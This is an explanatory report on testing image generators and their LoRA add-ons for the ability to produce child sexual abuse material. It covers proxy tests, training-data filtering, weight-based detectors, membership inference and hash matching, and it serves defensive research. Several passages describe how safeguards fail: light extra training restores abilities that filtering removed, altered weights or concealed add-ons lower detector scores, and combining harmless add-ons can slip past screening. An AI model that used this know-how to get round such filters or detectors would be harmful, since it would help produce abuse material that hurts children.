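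| Lawful adult content | Request a sexual image of an adult | A product that blocks adult nudity will also block child nudity |

Component tests are most useful when a component is missing, because a model that cannot draw people cannot draw a child being abused. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier model whose developers removed pictures of people from its training data and afterwards could not get it to produce any. Few customers would want such a limited generator. A model may also still have a component that seems to be missing. Mai and colleagues cite research in which a model that had apparently unlearned nudity produced it again when the researchers used the model differently.

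A developer can disconnect the image generator and test only the filter that screens requests, so no picture can result. This measures the filter and not the model behind it, so it reveals nothing about copies of the model that people run without the filter. A published refusal score has the same limit. Kale and colleagues add that testers' requests may not resemble what offenders write, and most organisations have no offender data to compare them with.

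Tests with adult content can expose a product that has no safeguards. Mai and colleagues cite an audit of 155 face-swap services in which 70 per cent complied with requests to put faces into nude images. A service that does this for any adult may have nothing to stop it doing the same to a child. But such tests reveal little about a product that allows adult nudity by design, because the safeguard that matters there is recognising children.

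A harmless pair comes closest to the real question, which is whether the model can put two particular things together in one picture.

### How a model combines what it learned separately

Concept fusion is possible because a generator trained on captioned pictures can learn hair colour, clothing and age as partly separate properties and combine them in new ways. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing images of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content, even if the dataset contains no CSAM.

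In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied fusion with coloured shapes. They trained small diffusion models on 5,000 pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. They left some combinations out of the training data, then asked the models to generate them. The models first learned the combinations they had seen, then unseen ones that differed from these in one property, and finally, quite suddenly, a small blue triangle, which differed in two.

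Their explanation is that the model must get every property right at once, so the chances multiply. If it gets shape, colour and size right half the time each, all three will be right in only one picture in eight. At 90 per cent each, the figure is 73 per cent. Okawa and colleagues express the same idea in a simple formula. Suppose that in each training step a model has probability *p* of learning any one ability. The probability that it has learned all *n* abilities after *t* steps is then

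(1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*

This rises later and more steeply for larger *n*. So when a tester finds that a model cannot combine two things, a slightly larger model, or the same model with slightly more training, may be able to.

Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of training examples of a combination, from none to 300. The model learned to change a shape's colour after about 10 examples, but needed more to change the shape itself. They suggested that a developer might not have to remove every harmful picture, as long as the number left stayed below a critical threshold. Later work on filtering for child safety builds on this idea. However, the threshold differed between two properties of the same simple drawings, and Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models.

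*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimates that three text-to-image models needed between 200 and 600 pictures to imitate a particular person's face or an artist's style. Such imitation is a different ability from combining two broad categories, so these numbers are not a safe limit for pictures of children.

### Blond hair and eyeglasses

Kale and colleagues used photographs of celebrities to look for a threshold. They trained small image generators on 4,000 pictures of blond people without glasses and between 64 and 4,000 pictures of non-blond people with glasses. No training picture showed a blond person with glasses, so the generators could only produce one through fusion.

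With 750 pictures of glasses in the training data, about 0.1 per cent of the results showed a blond person wearing them. Increasing the number of pictures by a third, to 1,000, raised the rate to 1.5 per cent, about 15 times as high.

Those figures measure propensity, which is how often a model produces something when nobody makes a special effort to obtain it. Kale and colleagues also measured capability, which is how often the model produces the combination when a tester deliberately tries to draw it out. They tested this with black hair and glasses. The model produced the combination 9 per cent of the time with 64 pictures of glasses and 27 per cent of the time with 250.

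The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the hair colour changed along with the method, and black hair may be easier to combine with glasses. Even so, a developer who had measured only propensity might have concluded that 750 pictures were nearly harmless, although a determined tester in the other experiment succeeded more than a quarter of the time with only 250.

A low rate also offers less protection than it seems to, because an offender can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. At a rate of 1.5 per cent, about 200 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of success. At 0.1 per cent, it takes about 3,000 attempts, or a little over four hours at five seconds a picture. A low rate mainly protects people who would otherwise come across the material by accident.

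### Removing children from the training data

Creţu and colleagues came closer to the real problem by asking whether a developer could prevent CSAM by removing children from the training data. They filtered out children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct", and because removing all pictures of children would remove CSAM too. Their substitute for CSAM was an image of a child wearing glasses. Like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers take them for a child.

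The first difficulty was filtering out the pictures of children. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of detecting children from pictures, captions or both. On CC3M, a collection of 2.3 million captioned images, the best method found 93.9 per cent of the pictures of children. It also wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the test pictures that showed no child, so a developer using it would throw away a lot of harmless data.

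They also used LAION-Face, a collection of 34.3 million pictures with human faces. Running the most accurate method on it would have taken an estimated 11,920 days, or nearly 33 years, so they used the CC3M filter instead, which found only 87.3 per cent of the children. The 94 per cent figure that Kale and colleagues quote from this study therefore applies only to the smaller collection.

Creţu and colleagues then trained generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered collections, prompted them for pictures of children wearing glasses, and recruited people to judge the results. An attempt counted as a success if the judge was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child in glasses.

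| Result | CC3M | LAION-Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures of children removed | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Pictures of children left | At least 9,800 | About 519,000 |
| Attempts for a 95% chance of success after filtering | 12 | 9 |
| The same, after an automated search for better wording | 9 | 7 |
| Average apparent age without filtering | 7.6 years | 7.4 years |
| Average apparent age with filtering | 15.0 years | 15.4 years |

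Filtering failed to prevent the combination with either collection. Needing 12 attempts means that 22 to 24 per cent of the pictures showed the combination, which is far too many for a safeguard against CSAM. Filtering protected less well with the larger collection, but the filter also missed a larger share of the children there.

The filter had some effect. Judges were much less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed a child in glasses, and the children they saw looked about twice as old. Their average apparent age was 15, so many of the pictures must have been close to the boundary between child and adult, where "slightly confident" is a generous test. A stricter rule would have raised the number of attempts needed, but the filter would still have failed as a defence because the law protects 15-year-olds too.

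Most of this protection disappeared when Creţu and colleagues gave the filtered models a little extra training on ordinary pictures of children. The CC3M model then needed one more attempt than the unfiltered version, and the LAION-Face model needed no more. The apparent ages fell to 11.3 and 9.9. Filtering also made no significant difference when the researchers adapted models to show one particular child.

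The researchers then tested whether a perfect filter would do better, using an existing model and a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained, so the model could not have seen it. The model failed to produce the character, even when given detailed descriptions. After some further training on pictures of the character, 87 out of 100 results showed it wearing glasses.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters give limited protection when a company keeps control of its model, and none when people can download and change it. The cartoon experiment is good evidence for the second claim, at least for harmless content, because even perfect detection of children would not have changed its result. Filtering also had side effects, such as making the LAION-Face model worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the dataset's pictures of playgrounds had children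 in them.

Even this substitute was not entirely harmless. To test adaptation to a particular child, Creţu and colleagues used public photographs of three child actors. They kept the pictures within the team, did the judging themselves and promised to delete the models, but later questioned whether they should have used photographs from the children's social media. A generator that can reproduce a real child's face could be misused, even if the test only adds glasses.

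### When does the inference hold?

The two glasses experiments test different things. Kale and colleagues excluded every example of the combination, so their result is clear evidence of fusion. Creţu and colleagues removed most pictures of children, but some of those the filter missed may have shown children in glasses, and their models could have learned partly from these. Their study is therefore a test of imperfect filtering more than of fusion alone, though a developer whose filter has missed some CSAM is in a similar position.

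Whether a model can combine two concepts also depends on which concepts they are. Okawa and colleagues describe an image model that could produce lizards and goldfish in new colours but failed with pandas, changing the background or the lighting instead. A tester who had used lizards as a substitute for pandas would have wrongly concluded that the model could produce pandas in new colours.

Tests with glasses could overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to produce CSAM. Glasses are a small object on the face, whereas CSAM can involve whole bodies and poses and may not show a face at all. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than their substitute, so a model that can generate glasses might still fail to generate CSAM. On the other hand, commercial generators learn from far more data than these experimental models did, and Creţu and colleagues expect filtering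 to work less well on them. A more demanding substitute would be more representative of CSAM, but even an unfiltered model might need to be much larger to produce that substitute.

Mai and colleagues give two more reasons why a result from a proxy might not apply to the forbidden content. A model's weights may represent that content differently from the substitute, so a method that detects or removes one could miss the other. Offenders may also customise models in ways the experiment doesn't reproduce. In either case, researchers could overstate their results or overlook an important weakness.

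Research on extra training shows how easily a harmless substitute could mislead a developer. When Okawa and colleagues trained a model further on missing combinations of shapes, it still failed on some of them and forgot things it had known. They concluded that such training is generally not enough to create new abilities. Creţu and colleagues later found that extra training almost completely restored an ability that had been filtered out. The experiments differed in scale and in what the models already knew, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. But a developer who had relied on the shapes experiment would have trusted a filter that any user with a downloaded copy of the model could undo.

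A bad result on a proxy test is more informative than a good one. The model could still generate children in glasses, which disproves the general claim that removing 94 per cent of a concept stops a model from combining it with others. It does not prove that the same model would produce CSAM. If the model had failed to generate children in glasses, the developer would have learned less, because it might still have combined a different pair of concepts, or a more persistent tester might have succeeded. Mai and colleagues also cite benchmarks in which small changes in wording altered how well models combined concepts, so a few failed requests are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

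Even if the substitute is perfect, sample size limits what a good result can show. A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 attempts can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. Creţu and colleagues propose judging a defence by how long an offender would need to defeat it, and mention 20 years as a possible standard. At five seconds a picture, the offender's success rate would have to be below about one in 42 million, which is too low for anyone to confirm by looking at pictures.

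Proxy tests are more reliable when a developer uses them to compare two versions of the same model. If a new filter reduces the rate of children in glasses from 60 per cent to 20, it has probably helped, whatever the rate for CSAM is. The developer still has to assume that the filter affects both combinations similarly, but not that their rates are equal.

### A comparison with real material

Researchers have compared a proxy with real material in tests of detectors, the programs that recognise illegal images. Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024), in *Detecting sexually explicit content*, worked with Dyżurnet, a Polish reporting hotline. They could not look at the illegal images, so they sent their programs to an isolated server, ran them on 7,688 images that the hotline's analysts had labelled, and received only the overall scores.

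Gutfeter and colleagues trained a detector to separate sexually explicit images from the rest, leaving age to another program. The detector was right 89.57 per cent of the time when trained on the hotline's material. When they trained it only on adult pornography and ordinary photographs, its accuracy on the hotline's images fell to 70.99 per cent.

About 64 per cent of the hotline's images were explicit, so a program that labelled every image explicit would have scored 64 per cent. A program trained on the lawful substitute scored only about seven points higher.

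The detector trained on lawful material did much worse on real reports than the one trained on the hotline's images, yet it scored higher on a separate test set of adult pornography and similar-looking harmless images (79.41 per cent against 74.47 per cent). A developer without access to the hotline would therefore have had no warning that it would do worse on real reports.

Some of the gap may come from the particular substitute, and a better lawful collection might have narrowed it. The adult pornography consisted of video frames, many of them nearly identical, and its makers used a different definition of explicit content. The results also don't apply directly to generators, because recognising an image and producing one are different tasks. But the study shows that adult content can be a poor guide to what a hotline receives, and Stability AI's tests for CSAM also rely on adult content.

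### Repeating proxy tests on real material

Mai and colleagues propose that researchers develop a method on lawful substitutes, and that an authorised organisation then repeat the experiments on the forbidden content under section 111 to check whether the results are similar. No tester can yet use section 111.

Suppose such a body measured how often each of ten image generators produced a child in glasses, then tested the same ten directly for CSAM. If both tests ranked the models in roughly the same order, developers elsewhere could use the glasses test to compare their own models with more confidence. But they could not estimate a model's CSAM rate from its glasses rate unless the relationship between the two was consistent across models. If two models both produced a child in glasses 20 per cent of the time, but one produced CSAM in 2 per cent of attempts and the other in 15 per cent,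 the glasses score would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release either.

The authorised body could publish how well the tests agreed without releasing any images or requests. An American company could then use the results without breaking federal law. The comparison would have to include models that users had customised, because Mai and colleagues expect substitutes for those models to differ from what offenders do. The body would also have to repeat the comparison as new kinds of generator appeared, because a substitute that worked for ten older models might not work for the next one.

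Researchers can test detectors without waiting for the regulations. The arrangement with Dyżurnet already lets outside researchers test a program on real images without seeing them, and other hotlines could offer the same service. Generators are harder to test because the test itself creates new illegal material. In Britain, an authorised body could make the comparison once section 111 is working. In the United States, which has no such defence, only the police could make it.

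## Can a model be judged without producing any output?

Non-generative evaluation means inferring what a model can do from its weights or internal activity, without having it produce any output. It already works well enough on LoRAs, the add-ons that specialise an image generator, to help a hosting site decide which uploads to examine. It cannot yet show whether a general-purpose model can produce CSAM.

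Hosting sites have the most immediate use for a test that requires no output. They receive far more add-ons than anyone could test by hand, even if the law allowed it. They also cannot rely on what uploaders tell them. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) examined 63,288 add-ons from a large hosting site and found detailed training records in only 21 per cent. Another 45 per cent recorded little more than the base model (the generator that the add-on modifies), the length of training and one trigger word. Uploaders can also falsify any of this information.

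### Gaussian probing step by step

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, introduced a method called Gaussian probing. The team, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, wanted to find out whether someone had trained an add-on directly on CSAM. The method measures how the add-on changes the base model's response to meaningless input:

1. The tester loads the add-on into its base model.
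2. The tester feeds the model random noise drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), with no prompt.
3. The model removes the noise in 30 steps, as it would when making a picture. At each step, software records the activity in a few chosen inner layers.
4. The software averages the records over all the steps, repeats the process with fresh noise, and averages the results again.
5. A linear classifier uses these averages to label the add-on as ordinary, adult or CSAM. It has learned to do this from add-ons whose content the researchers already know.

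In its simplest form, the average is

Φ(Δ) = (1 / *mT*) × Σ*ⱼ* Σ*ₜ* *H*ₜ(Δ, *ν*ⱼ)

Here Δ is the add-on, *ν*ⱼ is one of *m* noise samples, and *H*ₜ is a layer's activity at step *t* out of *T*. Suppose one unit in the layer has activities of 0.2 and 0.4 over two steps for the first noise sample, and 0.6 and 0.8 for the second. Its average is 0.5. A layer has many units, so each add-on has a list of averages, one per unit. For each label, the classifier multiplies each average by a learned number and adds up the results. It then picks the label with the highest total.

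A model can be judged without producing output only if training leaves a consistent mark on it. A small change to a model's weights shifts its internal activity roughly in proportion, and a LoRA add-on can change the weights in only a limited number of directions. If CSAM add-ons shift the activity differently from other add-ons, a simple classifier may be enough to separate them. Random noise is a natural input because a diffusion model always starts from it, and using it means the tester doesn't have to guess which words would activate the add-on.

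Gaussian probing produces no picture because it never runs the decoder, the separate component that carries out the last stage of image generation. These models work on a compressed version of the picture, and the decoder turns the finished version into pixels.

Accounts differ on how close the method comes to producing a finished picture. Zewe's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* quotes Suriyakumar as saying that the team never runs the model "all the way to the end". Africa and colleagues, who reproduced the method to compare it with their own, describe it as needing a full denoising run for each add-on. A completed run would leave a compressed picture in the computer's memory, which might count as an image under American law because a decoder could convert it into one. A cautious tester would therefore take legal advice on when to stop the run and what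 to delete.

Related methods search for the inputs that best separate one kind of model from another. Suriyakumar and colleagues decided against this because the search might find inputs that would generate CSAM, and a court might treat the search as evidence of intent to generate it.

### Does it detect the content or the training habits?

A detector like this can succeed for the wrong reason. If most people who make abusive add-ons used similar training settings, a classifier could learn to recognise those settings, and it would fail if somebody changed them. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this on adult pornography, which they could lawfully use.

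The researchers trained 1,000 add-ons on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on pornography, with randomly varied settings. They used three base models with 860 million to 12 billion parameters (individual weights). For comparison, they built a classifier that used a compressed copy of each add-on's raw weights.

Both classifiers were almost perfect when the add-ons in the test came from the same picture collections as those in the training set. The researchers treat this result as an upper limit, because real add-ons vary much more. When they tested the classifiers on add-ons from collections left out of training, both still did well, and the one using raw weights beat Gaussian probing on the smallest and largest models.

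To find out why, the team tested whether each method could tell apart add-ons trained on two collections of ordinary pictures, or on two collections of pornography. On the smallest and largest models, Gaussian probing did little better than guessing, while the raw-weight classifier could tell the collections apart. Probing therefore seems to respond mainly to whether the pictures are pornographic, but on the middle model it also picked up differences between collections. The experiment does not prove why the raw-weight classifier did better on new collections, since a classifier that can recognise a collection may not be relying on that ability.

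A test on public add-ons gives stronger support to probing. The team downloaded 493 ordinary and 525 adult add-ons from a hosting site and scored each method by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen adult add-on above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Gaussian probing scored 0.924 and raw weights 0.920.

The researchers then altered the test add-ons' weights without changing what the add-ons did. Probing scored 0.943 on the altered files, while the score for using raw weights fell to 0.832. This was only one kind of alteration, and Suriyakumar and colleagues say others need study.

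### The test on real CSAM add-ons

The team also tested the method on add-ons specialised for CSAM, which it accessed through authorised bodies. The researchers never possessed these add-ons or the images used to train them. They do not disclose where the add-ons came from or how they were verified, which is sensible for security but prevents outsiders from checking the labels. About 1,000 public add-ons served as the ordinary and adult examples.

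| Base model | CSAM add-ons tested | CSAM add-ons missed | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) | Ordinary add-ons wrongly flagged as CSAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest | 18 | 0 | 15% | Under 1% |
| Middle | 34 | 0 | 8% | Under 1% |
| Largest | 74 | 0 | 4% | 4.21% |

Gaussian probing identified every CSAM add-on (100 per cent recall). Raw weights were much less effective for separating CSAM add-ons from the others, with AUROC scores of 0.68 to 0.87.

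According to the paper's text, the classifier for the largest model wrongly labelled 4.21 per cent of ordinary add-ons and 1.90 per cent of adult ones as CSAM. A figure caption gives under 1 per cent for ordinary add-ons and 2 to 4 per cent for adult ones. Both statements can be right, although the two categories look swapped, because the caption's figure for ordinary add-ons covers only the two smaller models.

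Some of the adult add-ons may have been flagged correctly, because their makers could have included CSAM in the training pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend further inspection to find out.

The upper limits in the table are high because the samples are small. On the smallest model, the detector caught all 18 CSAM add-ons, but a detector that missed 15 per cent of such add-ons would still catch all 18 about one time in 20 (0.85^18 ≈ 0.05). The result therefore cannot rule out a miss rate that high.

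Even these limits hold only if the tested add-ons are typical, and those the authorities have found may be easier to recognise than the rest. The CSAM add-ons also came from a different source than the public ones, so the classifier may have learned something about the source as well as the content. The experiments with pornography reduce this concern but do not eliminate it.

The team used only four noise samples for the largest model, compared with 512 for the other two, because of limits on computing and security. This may have contributed to the largest model's higher rate of false alarms.

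### What "100 percent" means for a hosting site

In his article for MIT, Zewe reports that the method identified CSAM add-ons with "100 percent accuracy". That fairly describes its recall in this test, but accuracy normally also accounts for false alarms, and a hosting site would have to deal with many of them.

Suppose a site receives 10,000 add-ons, of which 10 are specialised for CSAM. A detector with perfect recall catches all 10. If it also flags 4 per cent of the other 9,990, it raises about 400 false alarms, and only one flag in 41 is correct. If it flags 1 per cent of them, it raises about 100 false alarms, and one flag in 11 is correct.

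The detector is still useful, because it has reduced 10,000 files to 410. The site could keep those files private while staff check the uploader's history, the description and any sample pictures. It should not delete them all automatically, and if it reported them all, the police would have to find 10 real cases among 400 mistakes. An American site also can't settle a doubtful case by generating a test image.

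A second detector would help if it made different mistakes. If it also flagged 4 per cent of harmless add-ons, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, only about 16 of the 400 false alarms would remain. Real detectors are likely to share some errors, so the true number would be higher.

The number of false alarms also depends on how many files are tested. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a hosting site that reported hundreds of thousands of new add-ons trained in one month. At 200,000 a month, a 4 per cent false-positive rate would mean 8,000 false alarms.

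### Reading the weights without running the model

Africa and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, test a model without running it. A LoRA is a set of changes to the base model's tables of weights, and standard linear algebra can break each change into a ranked list of simpler ones. Each simpler change responds to one pattern in the model's input by pushing the model's activity in one direction. The researchers keep only the direction for the strongest of these simpler changes, which they call *u*₁.

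In the simplest case, the whole change to a table of weights is

Δ*W* = *γwa*ᵀ

where *a* is the pattern that sets off the change, *w* is the direction of the push and *γ* is its strength. For an add-on that draws a particular cartoon dragon, *a* might correspond to the dragon's name and *w* to its appearance. In this case *u*₁ is the same direction as *w*, however strong the change is. The researchers join the directions from many layers into one list, which has 12,480 numbers for the smallest base model, and train a simple classifier on it. An ordinary computer processor can do the analysis.

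They tested the idea on 957 harmless add-ons for that model, covering seven kinds of subject, including birds, textures and computer-generated faces of different ages. The table compares the AUROC scores with those of Gaussian probing.

| Task | *u*₁ | Gaussian probing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognise which of seven subjects an add-on learned | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Tell apart add-ons trained on adult, youth and child faces | 0.993 | 0.967 |
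| Tell apart add-ons trained on different groups of animals | 0.987 | 0.860 |

Combining the two methods raised the score on the seven subjects to between 0.993 and 0.995. The methods seem to make partly different mistakes, which is what a site would want from a second detector.

The age detector also raised few false alarms. Across 627 add-ons that had nothing to do with age, it never assigned one to an age group with more than 70 per cent confidence. When the researchers altered the weights, its score dropped slightly, from 0.992 to no lower than 0.971. On 60 add-ons built to conceal what they had learned, the score fell to 0.83 overall but was 0.96 for recognising those trained on children. Africa and colleagues found two other moderately effective evasion techniques but withheld the details.

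All of these tests used harmless substitutes, so they have the same weakness as other proxy tests. A detector can score lower when the data changes. One for bird add-ons scored 0.957 when the researchers trained and tested it on birds from two picture collections. When they trained it on one collection and tested it on the other, it scored 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which collection they used for training. Moving from harmless faces to CSAM would be a much bigger change.

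An age detector also covers only half of what makes an add-on illegal, so it could flag one that illustrates children's books. A site would need to combine it with evidence of sexual content, and Africa and colleagues did not test that combination. Gaussian probing has been tested on real CSAM add-ons, while the *u*₁ method takes less compute and produces no partly generated image whose legality could be disputed.

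### Checking for a known person or character

Another approach checks an add-on against pictures of whatever the tester is looking for. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, add noise to a reference picture and ask the base model and the adapted model to estimate that noise. They then compare the errors:

(adapted model's error)² − (base model's error)²

If the add-on has learned the person or character in the picture, the adapted model should do better than the original. The software measures this difference on 100 pictures of unrelated subjects, then uses outlier detection to check whether the results for the reference pictures stand out. With 10 reference pictures, the method was right 92 per cent of the time for both celebrities and cartoon characters. The best methods that generated images and inspected them were right 75 and 79 per cent of the time.

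Mai and colleagues call this a loss-based approach, because "loss" is the error that training reduces. The method never generates an image, but Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that applying it to CSAM would require reference pictures that are themselves CSAM, which most testers may not legally hold. A hotline has such pictures, but its lawyers would have to decide whether running a suspect generator on them is lawful.

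The method looks more promising for NCII. A woman who suspects that an add-on can make fake nudes of her could supply ordinary photographs of herself for the test. Mai and colleagues describe existing methods as detecting categories of content, not individuals, but Yuan and colleagues tested theirs on 50 celebrities. A match would show that the add-on had learned the woman's face, but not that it makes intimate images, because a fan's portrait generator could give the same result.

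All these methods require the tester to decide in advance what to look for. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) considers the harder case of an add-on whose purpose nobody has disclosed. Comparing the add-on with its base model reveals many changes, including side effects of training, but does not show which of them its maker intended.

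### Was a particular image in the training data?

Testers use membership inference to estimate whether a model's training data included a particular picture. Models tend to perform better on examples they were trained on, so a tester gives each picture a score, such as the model's confidence in its answer, and treats an unusually high score as a sign that the picture was in the training data.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as an unusual score. The leading methods train "shadow models" to imitate the suspect model without using the picture, then compare their scores with the suspect model's. Shadow models need training data of the same kind as the picture, which most testers cannot lawfully obtain if the picture is CSAM.

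*Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale et al., 2025) simulated this restriction with harmless pictures, using models that sort pictures into categories and withholding one category from the tester. Shadow models failed badly because a shadow model that has never seen a category gives it no probability. Any confidence the suspect model shows in that category then looks like a sign that it trained on the picture, whether or not it did.

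Another method, quantile regression, did better than shadow models. It learns from pictures outside the training data to predict a separate threshold for each new picture, set so that only 1 in 100 pictures outside the training data should exceed it. On a collection with 20 categories, it found 3.8 per cent of the training pictures from the withheld category, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the pictures not used in training. Shadow models found 1.4 per cent, and random guessing would have found 1 per cent.

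Quantile regression is better than the alternative but still gives very weak evidence about any one picture. It would miss 96 out of every 100 pictures the model had trained on. Police with a large collection might learn more from the total number of flags. If they tested 1,000 known abuse images, they would expect about 10 flags if the model had trained on none of them and about 38 if it had trained on all of them. Such a large difference would be hard to explain by chance, but only if the 1 per cent error rate also held for abuse images. The police would have to check this with images they knew the model had not seen.

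Thaker and colleagues tested classifiers, not image generators, so these rates may not apply to LoRAs. Mai and colleagues cite studies in which membership inference worked better on small add-ons that had learned their few training pictures too closely, as many abusive add-ons do. But they still consider the method too unreliable for law enforcement, which needs a very low false-positive rate.

A related method, identity inference, tests whether a model was trained on pictures of a particular person. Researchers cannot yet show that the pictures were also sexual, or reconstruct the training pictures without already knowing a lot about them.

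### Specialisation as evidence of intent

Because the British and Texan laws against abusive generators depend on what someone made the tool for, showing that a generator can produce CSAM does not prove the offence. Evidence that an add-on is specialised comes closer to proving it, because training an add-on on CSAM is a choice that the owner of an ordinary generator has not made. Such evidence matters most when police seize a device with a generator on it but no prompts, pictures or messages to explain its purpose. Mai and colleagues report that there have been no prosecutions to show how courts would treat such a case, and they leave open how much evidence of specialisation would be enough.

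The same detector result can be much stronger evidence in a police investigation than on a hosting site. Suppose police have seized 100 add-ons from suspects and half are specialised for CSAM. A detector that flags all of those and 4 per cent of the rest would produce 52 flags, 50 of them correct. On the invented hosting site, only 10 of 410 flags were correct. A prosecutor who quoted the detector's error rate without explaining this difference could seriously mislead a jury.

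A correct flag is better evidence about the person who trained the add-on than about the person who has it. Somebody could have downloaded it under a misleading name, so prosecutors would still need evidence of what the defendant knew. The defence would also want to examine how the researchers validated the detector, but some of those details are secret for good reason. A court might need to let an independent expert inspect them in private.

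Mai and colleagues discuss two other measures that could help to establish purpose. Propensity is how readily a model produces abuse material compared with other content. Uplift is how much an add-on improves on what its base model can already do, so it would distinguish an add-on that introduces an abusive ability from one that leaves an existing ability in place. Measuring either directly means generating the material, so researchers would first need a way to estimate them for CSAM from weights or internal activity.

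### Harmless parts and general-purpose models

Screening add-ons one at a time can miss an ability that appears only when someone combines them. Mai and colleagues give the example of an ordinary model for filling in part of a picture, combined with an add-on trained on one person's face. Neither is an abuse generator by itself. Suriyakumar and colleagues excluded such combinations and studied only add-ons trained directly on harmful content.

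Investigators could try loading several files together and probing the result. Six files on a seized device would give 57 combinations of two or more, which is manageable, but a hosting site with 10,000 add-ons would have almost 50 million pairs alone. In either case, the classifier would need examples of harmful and harmless combinations to learn from. The tests so far do not show that it would recognise a harmful one.

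General-purpose base models are even harder to judge without output. A classifier can learn from thousands of add-ons for the same base model, but there are few base models, and their internal structures differ. A base model that can produce CSAM only through concept fusion also has no trace of training on CSAM to detect. According to Zewe, the MIT team wants to explore whether Gaussian probing can detect harmful abilities in base models. For now, developers preparing to release a new generator have to rely on training data checks and proxy tests.

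## What can hash matching detect, and what does it miss?

Hash matching can find copies of abuse images that somebody has already identified, including slightly altered copies. It is useful for checking what goes into an AI model, but much less useful for testing the model's output because it cannot recognise new images.

### Two kinds of hash

A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, gives identical files the same code, and two different files almost never share one. Changing a single pixel alters about half of the code's 256 bits (ones and zeros), so the new code looks unrelated to the old one. A match is therefore very strong evidence that two files are identical, but this method misses a known picture if a website compressed it during upload.

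A perceptual hash is a code that describes roughly how a picture looks, so similar pictures get similar codes. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed the best-known one, PhotoDNA, in 2009. Meta released a free alternative, PDQ, in 2019. PDQ shrinks a picture to a small grey version and measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark. Each measurement becomes one bit of the hash, a 1 if it is above the median and a 0 if it is below. To compare two pictures, software counts the bits that differ. Meta suggests treating two pictures as a match if they differ by 31 bits or fewer.

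### Choosing a threshold

A toy version needs only 16 bits. Divide a picture into a grid of 16 squares, and write 1 for each of the eight brightest squares and 0 for the rest. Suppose the list contains one photograph, of a lighthouse, with the code 1100 1010 0111 0001. Four more pictures arrive:

| Picture | Code | Bits that differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller copy of the lighthouse | 1100 1001 0111 0001 | 2 |
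| Unrelated picture of a harbour | 1100 0110 1011 0001 | 4 |
| Heavily edited copy of the lighthouse | 1010 1100 0111 0100 | 6 |
| Unrelated picture of a dog | 0110 0011 1101 0100 | 8 |

With a threshold of 0, the software misses both copies. With a threshold of 2, it finds the smaller copy, misses the edited one and makes no false matches. It needs a threshold of 6 to find the edited copy, but then it also matches the harbour, and at 8 it matches the dog too. No threshold sorts all four correctly, because the harbour's hash is closer to the original's than the edited copy's is.

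Longer codes make such overlaps rarer, but unrelated pictures can still share a layout, such as a pale shape on a dark background. False matches also add up when the list and the collection are both large. If an unrelated picture has a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching any single entry, its chance of a false match against a list of 12 million entries is about 1 in 83,000. A developer who scans two billion pictures would get about 24,000 false matches.

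### Who holds the lists

Hotlines compile the main hash lists. NCMEC analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list for technology companies. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Using the list is voluntary, and most of the more than 2,000 companies registered to send NCMEC reports don't use it. The IWF offers small businesses a matching tool called *Image Intercept*.

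These hashes contain no viewable pictures, but the public isn't allowed to use them, so a researcher without an institutional partner can't check a dataset against them.

Hash matching spares people from viewing the same abuse repeatedly. Once analysts have labelled a file, software can recognise copies of it. In 2025 companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images, only 13.9 million of them distinct. Images of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Someone still has to view the original, and a loose matching threshold reduces the benefit by sending harmless images to reviewers.

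### Checking training data

AI developers use hash matching mainly to clean training data. Software hashes every picture in a collection and compares the hashes with the list. The developer then removes and reports any matches before training begins. Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic say they search their training data for CSAM, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation. Google and OpenAI had found and reported possible CSAM, while Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data.

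A 2023 audit showed why these checks matter. LAION-5B, a dataset from the German non-profit LAION, listed the web addresses of about 5.85 billion pictures with their captions. Several popular image generators had learned from parts of it. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined it in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), using a method that did not require him to look at the images:

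1. He used the dataset's own scores for unsafe content to pick out the entries most likely to be illegal.
2. He sent their web addresses to a PhotoDNA service, which checked the pictures that were still online against known CSAM.
3. He searched for entries whose numerical descriptions closely resembled those of the matches, since these might be abuse images that nobody had listed.
4. He passed suspected material to outside bodies, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, for confirmation.

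Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, about one in 1.8 million, and the outside bodies confirmed 1,008 images as CSAM. Thiel considered the first figure an undercount because many links no longer worked, the hash lists were incomplete and the dataset's safety scores were unreliable.

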